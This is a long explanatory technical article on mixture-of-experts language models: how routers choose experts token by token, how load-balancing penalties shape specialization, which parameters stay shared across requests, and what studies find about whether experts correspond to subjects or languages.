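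The 2021 Switch Transformer sends each token to one expert. Shazeer and colleagues had thought that a router needed to compare at least two experts to learn. Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough, and that using one reduced computation and traffic between chips. In one comparison, a Switch model reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while a mixture using two experts per token took 80 hours and a larger dense model took 131. They said they wanted as many parameters as possible while keeping the computation for each example constant, and they trained models with up to a trillion parameters.

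GShard and Switch Transformer both limit how many tokens an expert can process at once. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a 25 percent margin, for example, each Switch expert has room for 125 tokens. If the router sends an expert 140, the last 15 skip the layer, and their hidden states pass to the next layer unchanged. This happened to fewer than 1 percent of tokens in Switch Transformer, so it did little damage. But an AI service that returned some customers' documents unprocessed when it was busy would soon lose those customers.

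The Chinese company DeepSeek returned to the goal of making experts specialize. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that when a model has only 8 or 16 experts per layer, each one has to store very different kinds of knowledge, while several also store the same common knowledge. They split each expert into several smaller ones and used proportionally more of them per token. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion for the same amount of computation. They also added shared experts, which process every token, so that the others would not each have to learn the common knowledge.

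A 16-billion-parameter model of this design performed about as well as Meta's dense model LLaMA 2 7B while using about 40 percent as much computation. Dai and colleagues also penalized imbalance lightly across individual experts and more heavily across chips, because too much pressure to balance can make the model worse.

DeepSeekMoE therefore revives part of the 1991 aim but makes a single expert less like a service. Each expert is smaller, works alongside several others, and relies on the shared experts for common knowledge. Its designers wanted each expert's knowledge to be focused, but the focus need not be a recognizable subject.

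### Current models

Many of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, now follow this pattern. The table shows how few of their parameters some of these models use for each token. The figures for DeepSeek's models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own report. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that, when it came out in November 2026, ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of programming and agentic work. The model's name, like Qwen3's, gives the total and active parameters in billions.

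| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

The number of experts varies widely. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 per layer and uses 8 for each token, with no shared expert, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 out of 256, plus one shared expert, according to *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 16 out of 896, plus two shared experts, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster. From the dimensions that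 paper gives, each expert has about 33 million parameters. The router can choose 16 of the 896 in more than 10³³ ways.

### What training rewards

The objective for training a modern mixture of experts usually has two main parts:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *L*(balance)

The first part scores the whole model's next-token predictions, and the second is a penalty like the one in the table of four experts. Some developers now do most of the balancing without a penalty. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 add a correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. Training raises the correction for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many.

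Neither part of the objective rewards an expert for handling a task by itself. In 1991, each expert produced a complete answer, so researchers could calculate the error of each one. An expert in DeepSeek-V4 produces a list of numbers for later layers to process, and there is no correct list to compare it with. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) explains that even in a simpler mathematical setting, good predictions from a mixture don't guarantee that one can work out what its experts do. Changes in experts that work together can partly cancel out. Outputs of 6 and 14 have the same average as outputs of 8 and 12, so we can't work out from the average alone which pair produced it.

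Experts may still specialize even if the training objective doesn't name their specialties. The 1991 objective didn't mention "heed" or "hid", and Shazeer and colleagues reported that their experts tended to specialize by grammar and meaning. But training will favour whatever division improves the model's predictions and keeps the load even, whether or not it matches a task a developer might want to test or remove.

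DeepSeek's recent choices suggest that it doesn't expect experts to correspond to subjects. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula chooses the experts for each token based only on which token it is. If "bank" is a single token, it goes to the same experts in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan.

To create specialists in mathematics, programming and other areas, the company fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model for each. It also calls these models experts, although each is a complete language model. It then used more than ten of them to teach one final model, which generated text and learned to match the probabilities that the relevant specialists gave to each possible next token. This last step does not reserve any of the final model's parameters for mathematics or programming.

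## What does the router choose, and how much of the network stays shared?

Each expert layer in a mixture of experts has its own router, which picks experts for one token at a time. Even a short sentence therefore involves hundreds of choices, whereas a dispatcher between whole models makes a single choice for each request.

### One sentence, token by token

The sentence "The surgeon sued the hospital over an infected wound" concerns both law and medicine. Suppose someone sends it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller relative of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, uses 8 experts per token and has no shared expert. For simplicity, this example treats each of the nine words as one token.

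The model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. "Sued" gets the same list here as in any other sentence. The attention block in the first layer then adds information from "The" and "surgeon", but not from "hospital", because attention in these models only reaches back to earlier tokens. The router scores the 128 experts on the resulting hidden state and picks the eight highest-scoring ones. These eight process the hidden state, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to it. The same router also picks eight experts for each of the other tokens. Two tokens may have several experts in common or none.

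The second layer has a different router and 128 different experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that expert 0 in one layer has no inherent connection to expert 0 in the next. By the end of the 48th layer, the routers have made 9 × 48 = 432 choices of eight experts each. Each token of the model's reply also goes through all 48 layers, so a reply of 200 tokens takes roughly another 9,600 choices.

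No single expert therefore handled the request. Even if an expert in layer 20 responded mainly to legal words and processed "sued", seven other experts in that layer would process the word too, and eight more would process it in layer 21.

### How many experts does a request use?

A router can choose 8 experts out of 128 in

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.43 trillion

ways. Suppose it chose among these sets evenly, and independently for each token. Two neighbouring tokens would then have only half an expert in common on average. Each expert would have an 8 in 128 chance of processing any given token, so the chance that it was still unused after *n* tokens would be

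(1 − 8/128)*ⁿ*

If each token went to a random one-sixteenth of a layer's experts, the chance that a given expert was still unused would be 52 percent after 10 tokens, 14 percent after 30, and about 0.16 percent after 100. A request the length of a short paragraph would therefore usually involve every expert in the layer.

In practice, routers use some experts more than others. *Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B used on 8,000 tokens each of prose, code, mathematics and medical text. About half of the experts (52.5 percent) handled 95 percent of the traffic. An expert that processed one token also processed the next 44 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent by chance. Choosing evenly at random would give only 6 percent, so Suram's chance figure presumably accounts for some experts being used more than others.

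A single request can use the experts less evenly than many requests do together. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) traced 122 conversations through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts per layer. One prompt relied heavily on a handful of experts, while all the prompts together used the experts about equally. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) cites an earlier measurement from the MoE-Infinity system, in which requests with 512-token prompts and 32-token replies activated only 3 to 20 percent of the experts.

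It is hard for an operator to load only the experts that a request needs, because it is hard to tell which ones those are before the request has finished. In Suram's figures, the less-used half of the experts still handled 5 percent of the traffic. If those experts shared it evenly, each would have roughly a 50 percent chance of processing at least one of the next 100 tokens. An expert that a request rarely uses is still available to it, which matters if the developer wants that expert's abilities to be unavailable.

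### One choice for a whole task

Researchers can also design a router to choose less often. Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this with translation models at Google in *Beyond Distillation*, mainly to make the models more efficient to run. Their first models translated between English and 15 other languages. Each had an encoder, which processes the original sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Every second layer had 32 experts, and the router used two at a time.

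In sentence-level routing, the router received the average of a sentence's token representations, so every token in the sentence went to the same experts. In task-level routing, the router received only a label for the target language or the language pair. It still learned which experts to use for each label. After training, though, it chose the same experts for every sentence translated into French, so a server that translated into French could load those experts and leave out the rest.

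The table shows the average quality over all the language pairs, measured in BLEU points, and the highest speed that each system reached.

| System | Average BLEU | Peak tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language pair | 21.0 | 230,000 |
| One dense model | 20.0 | 230,000 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 22.6 | 130,000 |
| Experts chosen for each sentence | 19.9 | 130,000 |
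| Experts chosen for each target language | 22.9 | 230,000 |
| By token in the encoder, by target language in the decoder | 23.6 | 230,000 |
| Experts assigned to tasks in advance | 17.6 | 230,000 |

The best version beat ordinary token-level routing by one point and ran almost twice as fast. It also beat the separate models, mostly on language pairs with fewer than a million training examples, where it scored 17.4 against their 11.8. On the other pairs it scored 28.5 against 28.2. Assigning experts in advance, instead of letting the router learn the assignment, worked worse than having no experts.

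To reduce computation, developers often use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. When Kudugunta and colleagues distilled their token-level model, the small model kept only 32 percent of the larger model's improvement over the dense model. Task-level routing avoids this loss because the developer can extract the parts that a language uses. The model that routed by target language in both halves had 533 million parameters, but translating into any one language needed only 155 million.

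This is much better for separate testing than ordinary experts are. The part that translates into French does exactly the same computation alone as it does inside the full model, so test results for one apply to the other. But that part is a complete translator, and it shares much of its network with the other languages. The shared parts are the attention blocks, the input vocabulary and the output layer, and the last two account for 98 million of the 155 million parameters. If a developer retrained these parts to improve French, translation into every other language would change as well.

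Kudugunta and colleagues then trained larger models on 204 language pairs, with 128 experts per layer and 13 billion parameters. Routing the decoder by target language cut the decoder parameters needed for a translation from 6.5 billion to about 200 million and multiplied peak speed by 2.6. Average quality fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.8. Translations out of English improved a little, while translations into English dropped from 36.3 to 34.9. The researchers suggested that dividing experts by task stops languages from learning from one another. But with target-language routing, all translations into English use the same few experts, so a shortage of capacity seems a more natural explanation for most of that drop.

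The larger model's router assigned Turkish, Uzbek and Ukrainian an expert in common, so deleting the experts for Turkish would probably damage the other two languages. Task-level routing guarantees that each task has a known set of experts, but several tasks may use the same ones.

Translation suits this method unusually well because the user names the target language. Chatbot users rarely label their messages as law or medicine, and the surgeon's sentence would need both labels.

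### Routing without labels

A model can infer a label from the text. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 router by Fan and colleagues that combined the representations of all the tokens in a sequence and made one choice for the whole sequence. They found this a viable alternative to labelled tasks and reported that it encouraged experts to specialize by subject. Sentence-level routing had done poorly in the Google translation models, so its success seems to depend on the task or design details.

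*Mixture-of-Clustered-Experts* (2025) combines routing by text with routing by token. It sorts similar texts into clusters and gives each cluster its own group of experts. A new text goes to the group for the nearest cluster, much as a request would be sent to a separate service. A router then picks experts within that group for each token, as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) tests a still simpler arrangement as a baseline. A small, separate language model reads the prompt, predicts its domain, and selects one specialist for the entire reply. Each specialist is a small set of extra parameters attached to the same frozen base model. The small model identified the domain almost perfectly when each prompt came from a single domain. In principle, though, using one specialist works less well for a request that crosses domains than token-level routing,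 which can change experts from token to token. Some developers now also train models that keep each document within one pool of experts.

### Keeping the same experts for longer

A router can also choose experts more than once without choosing at every token. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, first measured how often three open models changed their set of experts while writing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts, changed the set in a layer at about 95 percent of tokens. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which uses 4 of 128, changed it at about 99 percent. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which uses 10 of 512, changed it at practically every token. The rates hardly differed between chat, code, mathematics and six languages.

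These rates count any change, so a set that keeps three experts and replaces one counts as changed. They are therefore compatible with Suram's finding that an expert often processes two tokens in a row. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) suggests that sets change so often partly because the router strongly tends to send each token to particular experts regardless of context, and neighbouring tokens are usually different words.

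Shen and Henderson then added a small controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b. The controller limits the router to 16 of the 32 experts, and at each token it keeps or replaces this group. Training applies a fixed penalty for each replacement, so the controller learns to replace the group only when the predicted gain in quality is large enough. They also fine-tuned the rest of the model to match the original model's predictions.

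Without the controller, the router's choices would have required a new group of 16 experts at 55 to 59 percent of tokens. The controller cut this to about 4 percent, or once every 24 tokens, but accuracy fell from 79.5 to 72.5 percent on MMLU and from 71.5 to 64 percent on a test of competition mathematics. These scores come from 200 questions each, so they could be off by six or seven points. With groups of eight, MMLU accuracy fell to 48.5 percent.

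Changing groups seems to help. A fixed group of the 16 busiest experts scored only 55.5 percent on MMLU, though the comparison also favours the controller because its model had extra training. But 24 tokens is still only about a sentence. Layers also change groups at different times, and the router still picks four experts from the group for each token. Using groups may save memory, as intended, but it doesn't confine a request to one identifiable part of the network.

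Developers could also train for consistency from the beginning. Kayyam (2026), in *Sticky Routing*, adds a penalty for differences between the router's probabilities for neighbouring tokens. If *gₜ* is the list of probabilities for token *t*, the penalty is the average of

|*gₜ* − *gₜ₋₁*|²

which is 0 when the two lists are identical and 2 when the router is certain about both tokens but picks different experts. The model could minimize this by sending everything to one expert, so Kayyam also keeps the usual load-balancing penalty. In small language models with four experts per layer, the method reduced changes of expert by up to 59 percent, and the larger of the two models even predicted text slightly better.

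Suram tested nearly the same idea more strictly. He decided in advance that the penalty had to cut the number of times an expert was loaded from slow memory by at least 30 percent while raising perplexity by no more than 1 percent. His models had 137 million parameters and learned from prose, code and mathematics, whereas Kayyam's had at most 22 million and learned only from Wikipedia text. No setting met both criteria. The strongest cut loads by about 60 percent but raised perplexity by 2 to 3 percent, and the weakest left perplexity almost unchanged but cut loads by only 15 percent. A larger model with 340 million parameters did no better, although Suram thought it might have had too little training for the result to be conclusive.

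He also tried keeping subjects apart. In each layer of 16 experts, prose, code and mathematics each had four of their own and shared the remaining four. The penalty discouraged the router from going outside a subject's eight experts. This controlled routing very well. A fixed half of the experts could serve 99 percent of expert uses within a subject, up from 74 percent. Perplexity rose by 3.1 percent, which is too much for a developer who only wants to save memory but may be acceptable to one who wants to know which experts a subject uses. The result concerns only the router's choices and doesn't show that a subject's knowledge stayed in its experts.

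### What all requests share

Routing governs only the experts, and every token also passes through parts that the router never switches off. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, list these parts:

- The embeddings, which are the stored lists of numbers for each token at the start.
- The attention blocks.
- The normalization steps, which rescale hidden states so that their numbers stay in a manageable range.
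- The routers themselves.
- Any shared experts.
- The output layer, which turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

If a model has *N* experts per layer and uses *K* of them for a token, then

total parameters = *S* + *N* × *P*

active parameters = *S* + *K* × *P*

Here *S* is the number of parameters in the parts that are always active, and *P* is the size of one expert multiplied by the number of layers. (Some models have a few layers without experts, whose parameters also belong in *S*.)

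OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two open models has 36 layers and uses 4 of 128 experts in each layer for each token. The per-token expert figures below follow from that ratio.

| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and routers | 114.71 billion | 3.60 billion |
| Attention | 0.96 billion | 0.96 billion |
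| Embeddings | 0.58 billion | Not counted as active |
| Output layer | 0.58 billion | 0.58 billion |
| Total | 116.83 billion | 5.13 billion |

(The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) The attention blocks and output layer supply about 30 percent of the parameters that process any given token but hold only 1.3 percent of the stored parameters, so the stored share alone makes the model look more divisible than it is. The always-active share is even larger for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its published totals are 30.5 billion stored and 3.3 billion active parameters, and the equations above imply that about 1.5 billion are always active, nearly half of what each token uses.

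One expert in gpt-oss-120b has about 25 million parameters, or 0.02 percent of the model. The attention blocks contain less than 1 percent of the parameters, but without them the model would be useless because it could no longer relate one word to another.

The gpt-oss models have no shared expert, which is now unusual. Tao and colleagues list eleven models from 2026, and ten of them have at least one. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason that, in experiments for the model, versions without a shared expert tended to perform worse, while a second one added little. The model uses one shared expert plus 8 of 64 ordinary experts. Tao and colleagues also show that several shared experts are mathematically the same as one wider expert if the model doesn't weight them separately. A shared expert of this kind is an ordinary feed-forward block placed beside the other experts.

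A shared expert could make a model easier or harder to separate into parts. It may leave the other experts more specialized, which was the goal in DeepSeekMoE. But nothing in ordinary training prevents the shared expert from also learning chemistry or law, and an operator can't remove that knowledge by switching off other experts.

### How information moves between experts

The attention blocks also pass information between experts. Suppose an expert in layer 5 processes "infected" and adds numbers representing a complication after surgery to that word's hidden state. The attention block in layer 6 can copy some of this information to "wound", so the experts that process "wound" receive it even if none of them processed "infected".

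The formulas for a layer show why this happens. After the expert layer, the hidden state of token *t* is

*x*″*ₜ* = *x*′*ₜ* + Σ *Gᵢ*(*x*′*ₜ*) *Eᵢ*(*x*′*ₜ*)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, *Eᵢ* is an expert's output and *Gᵢ* is its weight. The next attention block gathers information for a later token *s* by computing

Σ *aₛₜ* *V* *x*″*ₜ*

This sum covers all the tokens up to and including *s*. The number *aₛₜ* is the attention that *s* pays to *t*, and *V* is a learned table of numbers. (A real block rescales the hidden states first and computes many such sums side by side.) Since *x*″*ₜ* contains the expert's output, the result contains the term

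*aₛₜ* *V* *Gᵢ*(*x*′*ₜ*) *Eᵢ*(*x*′*ₜ*)

So part of the expert's output for token *t* enters the hidden state of token *s*, which is the input to the next router and its experts. The attention block processes this part in the same way as the rest of the hidden state.

Attention can carry an expert's output to tokens much later in the text. In gpt-oss-120b, every second attention block covers only the most recent 128 tokens, but the others can cover the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens. An expert in the last layer has no attention block after it, so its output affects later tokens only through the next token the model writes, which the model then reads like any other. Attention does not connect one user's request to another's, but capacity limits on experts can still make requests in the same batch affect each other.

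Experts therefore have no private inputs. The hospital can keep a patient's other records out of a conversation, but it can't easily show them to one expert and hide them from another.

The same connections make it harder to trace an error. If the translation gives the wrong dose, the error may have started in an expert that processed the Polish word for "twice" hundreds of tokens earlier, rather than in the experts that processed the token where the number appears. Investigators could delete that earlier expert and run the letter again, but the deletion would also change the hidden states that later routers receive. Those routers might then choose other experts, so the new translation would reflect both the missing expert and the changed routes.

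## Do experts correspond to subjects that people would name?

To find out whether experts handle subjects with names, such as law or biology, researchers run texts on known subjects through a model and count which experts process the tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, summarize the counts with a ratio:

preference = (subject's share of the expert's tokens) / (subject's share of all tokens)

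Suppose 5 percent of all tokens are legal text. If legal text also makes up 5 percent of the tokens an expert processes, the expert's preference for law is 1, which is neutral. An expert that processed only legal text would have a preference of 20 for law and 0 for everything else. So if experts corresponded to subjects, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

### Early findings about words and syntax

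The first detailed studies mostly found experts that specialized in kinds of words. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) examined an encoder-decoder model. Some experts in the encoder mainly processed punctuation, others verbs, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. The nearest thing to a subject was an expert for visual descriptions. They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. They thought this might be because the router handled the decoder's tokens in smaller groups, 456 at a time instead of 2,048, and many of those tokens were placeholders, so each group covered a narrower range of meanings.

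Models that also process images can have experts for things people would name. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes one with experts for plants, eyes and textures.

Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) checked whether any experts specialized in fields such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran parts of The Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source, through the model and counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. The router's choices depended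 more on the form of the text. Indentation in computer code, for example, always went to the same experts.

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about their own model, which had 32 experts per layer. Its experts showed little preference for subjects or programming languages. Human languages made more difference. Simplified and traditional Chinese both relied heavily on the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean shared another. The strongest pattern was by individual token, with "ed" going to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would".

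This can make an expert look like a subject specialist when it isn't one. Expert 21 in the OpenMoE model processed a lot of code and mathematics, but the tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. Xue and colleagues also found that the router settled on experts for each token very early in training and kept to them even after the researchers cut the share of code in the training data from about half to a fifth.

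OpenMoE was a weak model, though, and did barely better than guessing on MMLU. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that it had too little training to route by context. They found that in gpt-oss-20b, uses of the word "apple" in everyday text and in code shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts a middle layer of the same model would use. Their predictor scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given only the current token, and 0.73 when given features extracted from the hidden state, which also reflects the earlier text. So in newer models, the token alone explains only part of the routing.

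### How load balancing can erase preferences

Other developers did find preferences by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and on OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, as evidence that texts from different domains activate markedly different sets of experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues write in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that OLMoE's experts differed more by domain than Mixtral's, but that the OLMoE report didn't discuss the reasons in detail.

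One possible reason is that Mistral AI may have made Mixtral's experts by copying the feed-forward blocks of an existing dense model, which would leave the experts very similar. Qiu and colleagues propose another reason, the way developers balance the load across experts.

Developers spread each training batch over many chips. Most open training software calculated the load-balancing penalty separately for the few texts on each chip, then averaged the results. The texts on one chip often came from a single domain, so the penalty pushed the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts even when all the texts were code.

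Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. The router confidently sends all legal text to expert A and all code to expert B. One chip holds legal text, and another holds the same amount of code. The penalty is proportional to *N* · Σ *fᵢPᵢ*, as in Switch Transformer, and its lowest value here is 1:

| Tokens used for the calculation | Fractions sent to A and B | *N* · Σ *fᵢPᵢ* |
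|---|---|---|
| Legal text only | 1, 0 | 2 |
| Code only | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Both together | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The penalty is at its maximum when calculated separately for each chip, so training will break up this division of labour. The two specialists can survive if the penalty is calculated over both chips together, because it is then at its minimum.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters and had the chips share their counts before calculating the penalty. With small-batch balancing, the experts' workloads looked much alike on code, mathematics and English literature, and the router chose no expert for more than 15 percent of the tokens in any subject. With large-batch balancing, the router clearly used some experts more than others, and it chose many experts for more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. But these preferences did not always follow subjects.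 Chinese legal texts and Chinese literature shared many of their busiest experts, so language seems to have mattered more than whether the text was law or literature.

The wider balancing also improved the models. In the smallest one, calculating the penalty over 512 texts instead of 4 raised the MMLU score from 41.6 to 43.5 percent and lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04. A larger sample of tokens might have helped just by making the counts less noisy, so the researchers also tried a random sample from the whole batch that was only as large as one chip's share. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the benefit came from the variety of the texts.

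Switching to large-batch balancing partway through training helps less than using it from the start. In a longer training run, perplexity was 7.38 with small-batch balancing throughout, 7.20 with large-batch balancing throughout, and 7.28 with a switch from small to large a tenth of the way through. This fits the finding from OpenMoE that routers settle early in training.

Whether a model has subject preferences may therefore depend on an engineering setting that its developers didn't think of as a choice about subjects. DeepSeek-V3's developers balanced over the whole batch, which may help explain what they found. Outsiders can't check this setting for many models. OpenAI, for example, hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. When Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on that model, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile, some experts had strong preferences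 for code from GitHub or papers from arXiv, but most preferences were close to 1.

### Meaning and language

Counts by subject don't separate what a text means from the words it contains. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. In one experiment, they took 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word and compared pairs in which the word had the same sense with pairs in which it didn't. For example, "carry" has different senses when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. In a second experiment, they kept the sentence and changed one word. In "My last show was glorious", for example, they replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", which means much the same, or "notable", which doesn't.

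They then measured how many experts the two versions had in common. If a layer has *N* experts and uses *k* per token, two random choices share *k*²/*N* experts on average. For *o* shared experts, the score is

(*o* − *k*²/*N*) / (*k* − *k*²/*N*)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical choices.

In all six models, from DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Meta, two uses of a word shared more experts when the meaning stayed the same. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and generally larger in larger models. It is statistically solid but small, with average differences of no more than about 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of 256 experts, a difference of 0.06 would be about half an expert. Meaning influences the router, but two senses of a word still share most of the experts they would share if the meaning were the same.

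Language has a larger effect, at least in some layers. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. For each layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over a passage and measured the distance from the English average. The distance was large in the first and last layers but small in the middle ones, so the middle layers use largely the same experts for every language the model understands. The models barely understand Bambara, a West African language, and routed it differently from English in every layer. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

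Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts in mathematics and medicine. They counted an expert as specialized if the share of tokens that used it was at least 30 percentage points higher in text on the subject than in general text, for example 40 percent versus 5 percent. No expert in the four models met this standard for both a subject and languages other than English.

They then changed the routing to see whether the subject experts mattered. From the 3,584 experts in 28 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they picked 22 that the model used especially often for English mathematics problems. Slightly raising those experts' routing scores increased accuracy on mathematics problems in ten other languages from 76.4 to 78.0 percent. Accuracy also improved in two other models and on medical questions.

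This is some of the best evidence for subject experts, because the researchers changed the routing and saw performance change. There is still some doubt about what the experts specialize in, because the mathematical and medical texts consisted of questions and instructions, while the general texts were ordinary passages. The method may also have picked out experts that respond to questions and instructions on any subject. In addition, an expert that processes 40 percent of mathematics tokens is not used for the other 60 percent.

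### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the most used experts hardly change from one subject to the next. They grouped MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and ranked the experts in each by average routing weight. To compare two domains, they divided the number of experts on both top lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models they tested.

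The researchers call the experts that stay near the top across domains a standing committee. Candidates had to be on the top list in more than 80 percent of the domains. Of these, the researchers kept the ones that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank. The table gives the ranges over each model's layers.

| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where it has more than half |
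|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues say the committee consistently takes most of the routing weight, but it does so in only 15 of these 90 layers. Still, one expert out of 128 that takes a seventh of the weight in every subject is clearly not a specialist in any of them. Committee members often processed words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms were scattered over many experts. The committees also seem to matter, since switching one off in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy from 39 percent to 12 percent or less in the layers the researchers highlighted, though they didn't systematically compare this with switching off other experts.

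The method probably undercounts the experts involved, because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Bandarkar and colleagues chose not to do this because routing varies so much between tokens. If every question ended with the same prompt, such as "Answer:", the last token would be identical in law and biology and might well go to the same experts in both. Suram instead counted all the tokens and found most of the traffic spread over about half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts.

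A second test partly answers this concern. Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran web text in ten languages through DeepSeek-V2-Lite, grouped it by language, and again found small committees with large shares. But many of the members were new. Of the 14 layers with published results for both tests, eight had one committee member in common and six had none. The committee seems stable across exam subjects but seems to depend quite heavily on the kind of text.

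### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain much of this from how a router calculates its scores. It multiplies the hidden state *h* by a table of numbers *P*. For two tokens *i* and *j*, the scores therefore differ by

*Phᵢ* − *Phⱼ* = *P*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)

If the hidden states are nearly the same, the scores are too, and the router will usually pick the same experts. (A tiny difference can still decide which expert gets the last place.)

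Hidden states with similar scores aren't necessarily similar. Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and the router uses the first as the score for expert A and the second as the score for expert B. The states (3, 1, 0) and (3.1, 0.9, 0) are close together and get similar scores. But (3, 1, 9) gets exactly the same scores as (3, 1, 0), although it is far away, because the router doesn't use the third number. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and real routers produce far fewer scores, so hidden states can differ in many ways that don't affect their scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five models that similar hidden states always had similar scores, while different ones only sometimes did.

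On this account, a subject affects routing only by affecting hidden states. The researchers compared 100 ordinary web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and texts with less similar hidden states tended to be less similar in which experts they used. That is enough to produce the preferences in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, even if no expert was set aside for mathematics. Explaining why an expert gets certain tokens therefore requires understanding the hidden states, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

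The same approach suggests why small-batch balancing erases preferences. Suppose each hidden state in a batch consists of a part *μ* that all the tokens share and a part *ξᵢ* of its own:

*hᵢ* = *μ* + *ξᵢ*

The shared part adds *Pμ* to every token's scores. If this gives expert A 2 extra points and expert B none, A will get too many tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified penalty and small scores, that good balance requires *μ* to add about the same amount to every expert's score, so that it no longer affects which expert is chosen.

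In a batch of only legal text, whatever marks the text as legal is part of *μ*, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a mixed batch, the router can use the legal content to distinguish some tokens from others. The researchers offer their result only as a possible explanation of what Qiu and colleagues found. They did see the router of gpt-oss-20b suppress the shared part in the model's deeper layers, and saw no such effect in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty. However, the two models' developers also used different training algorithms, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

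### Same question, different experts

Within a subject, the experts a text uses can depend as much on who wrote it as on what it is about. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions by 60 AI models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most used experts that together accounted for 80 percent of expert use. They measured the overlap between pairs of lists as before. For example, two lists of 20 experts with 15 in common contain 25 distinct experts, so they overlap by 15/25, or 60 percent.

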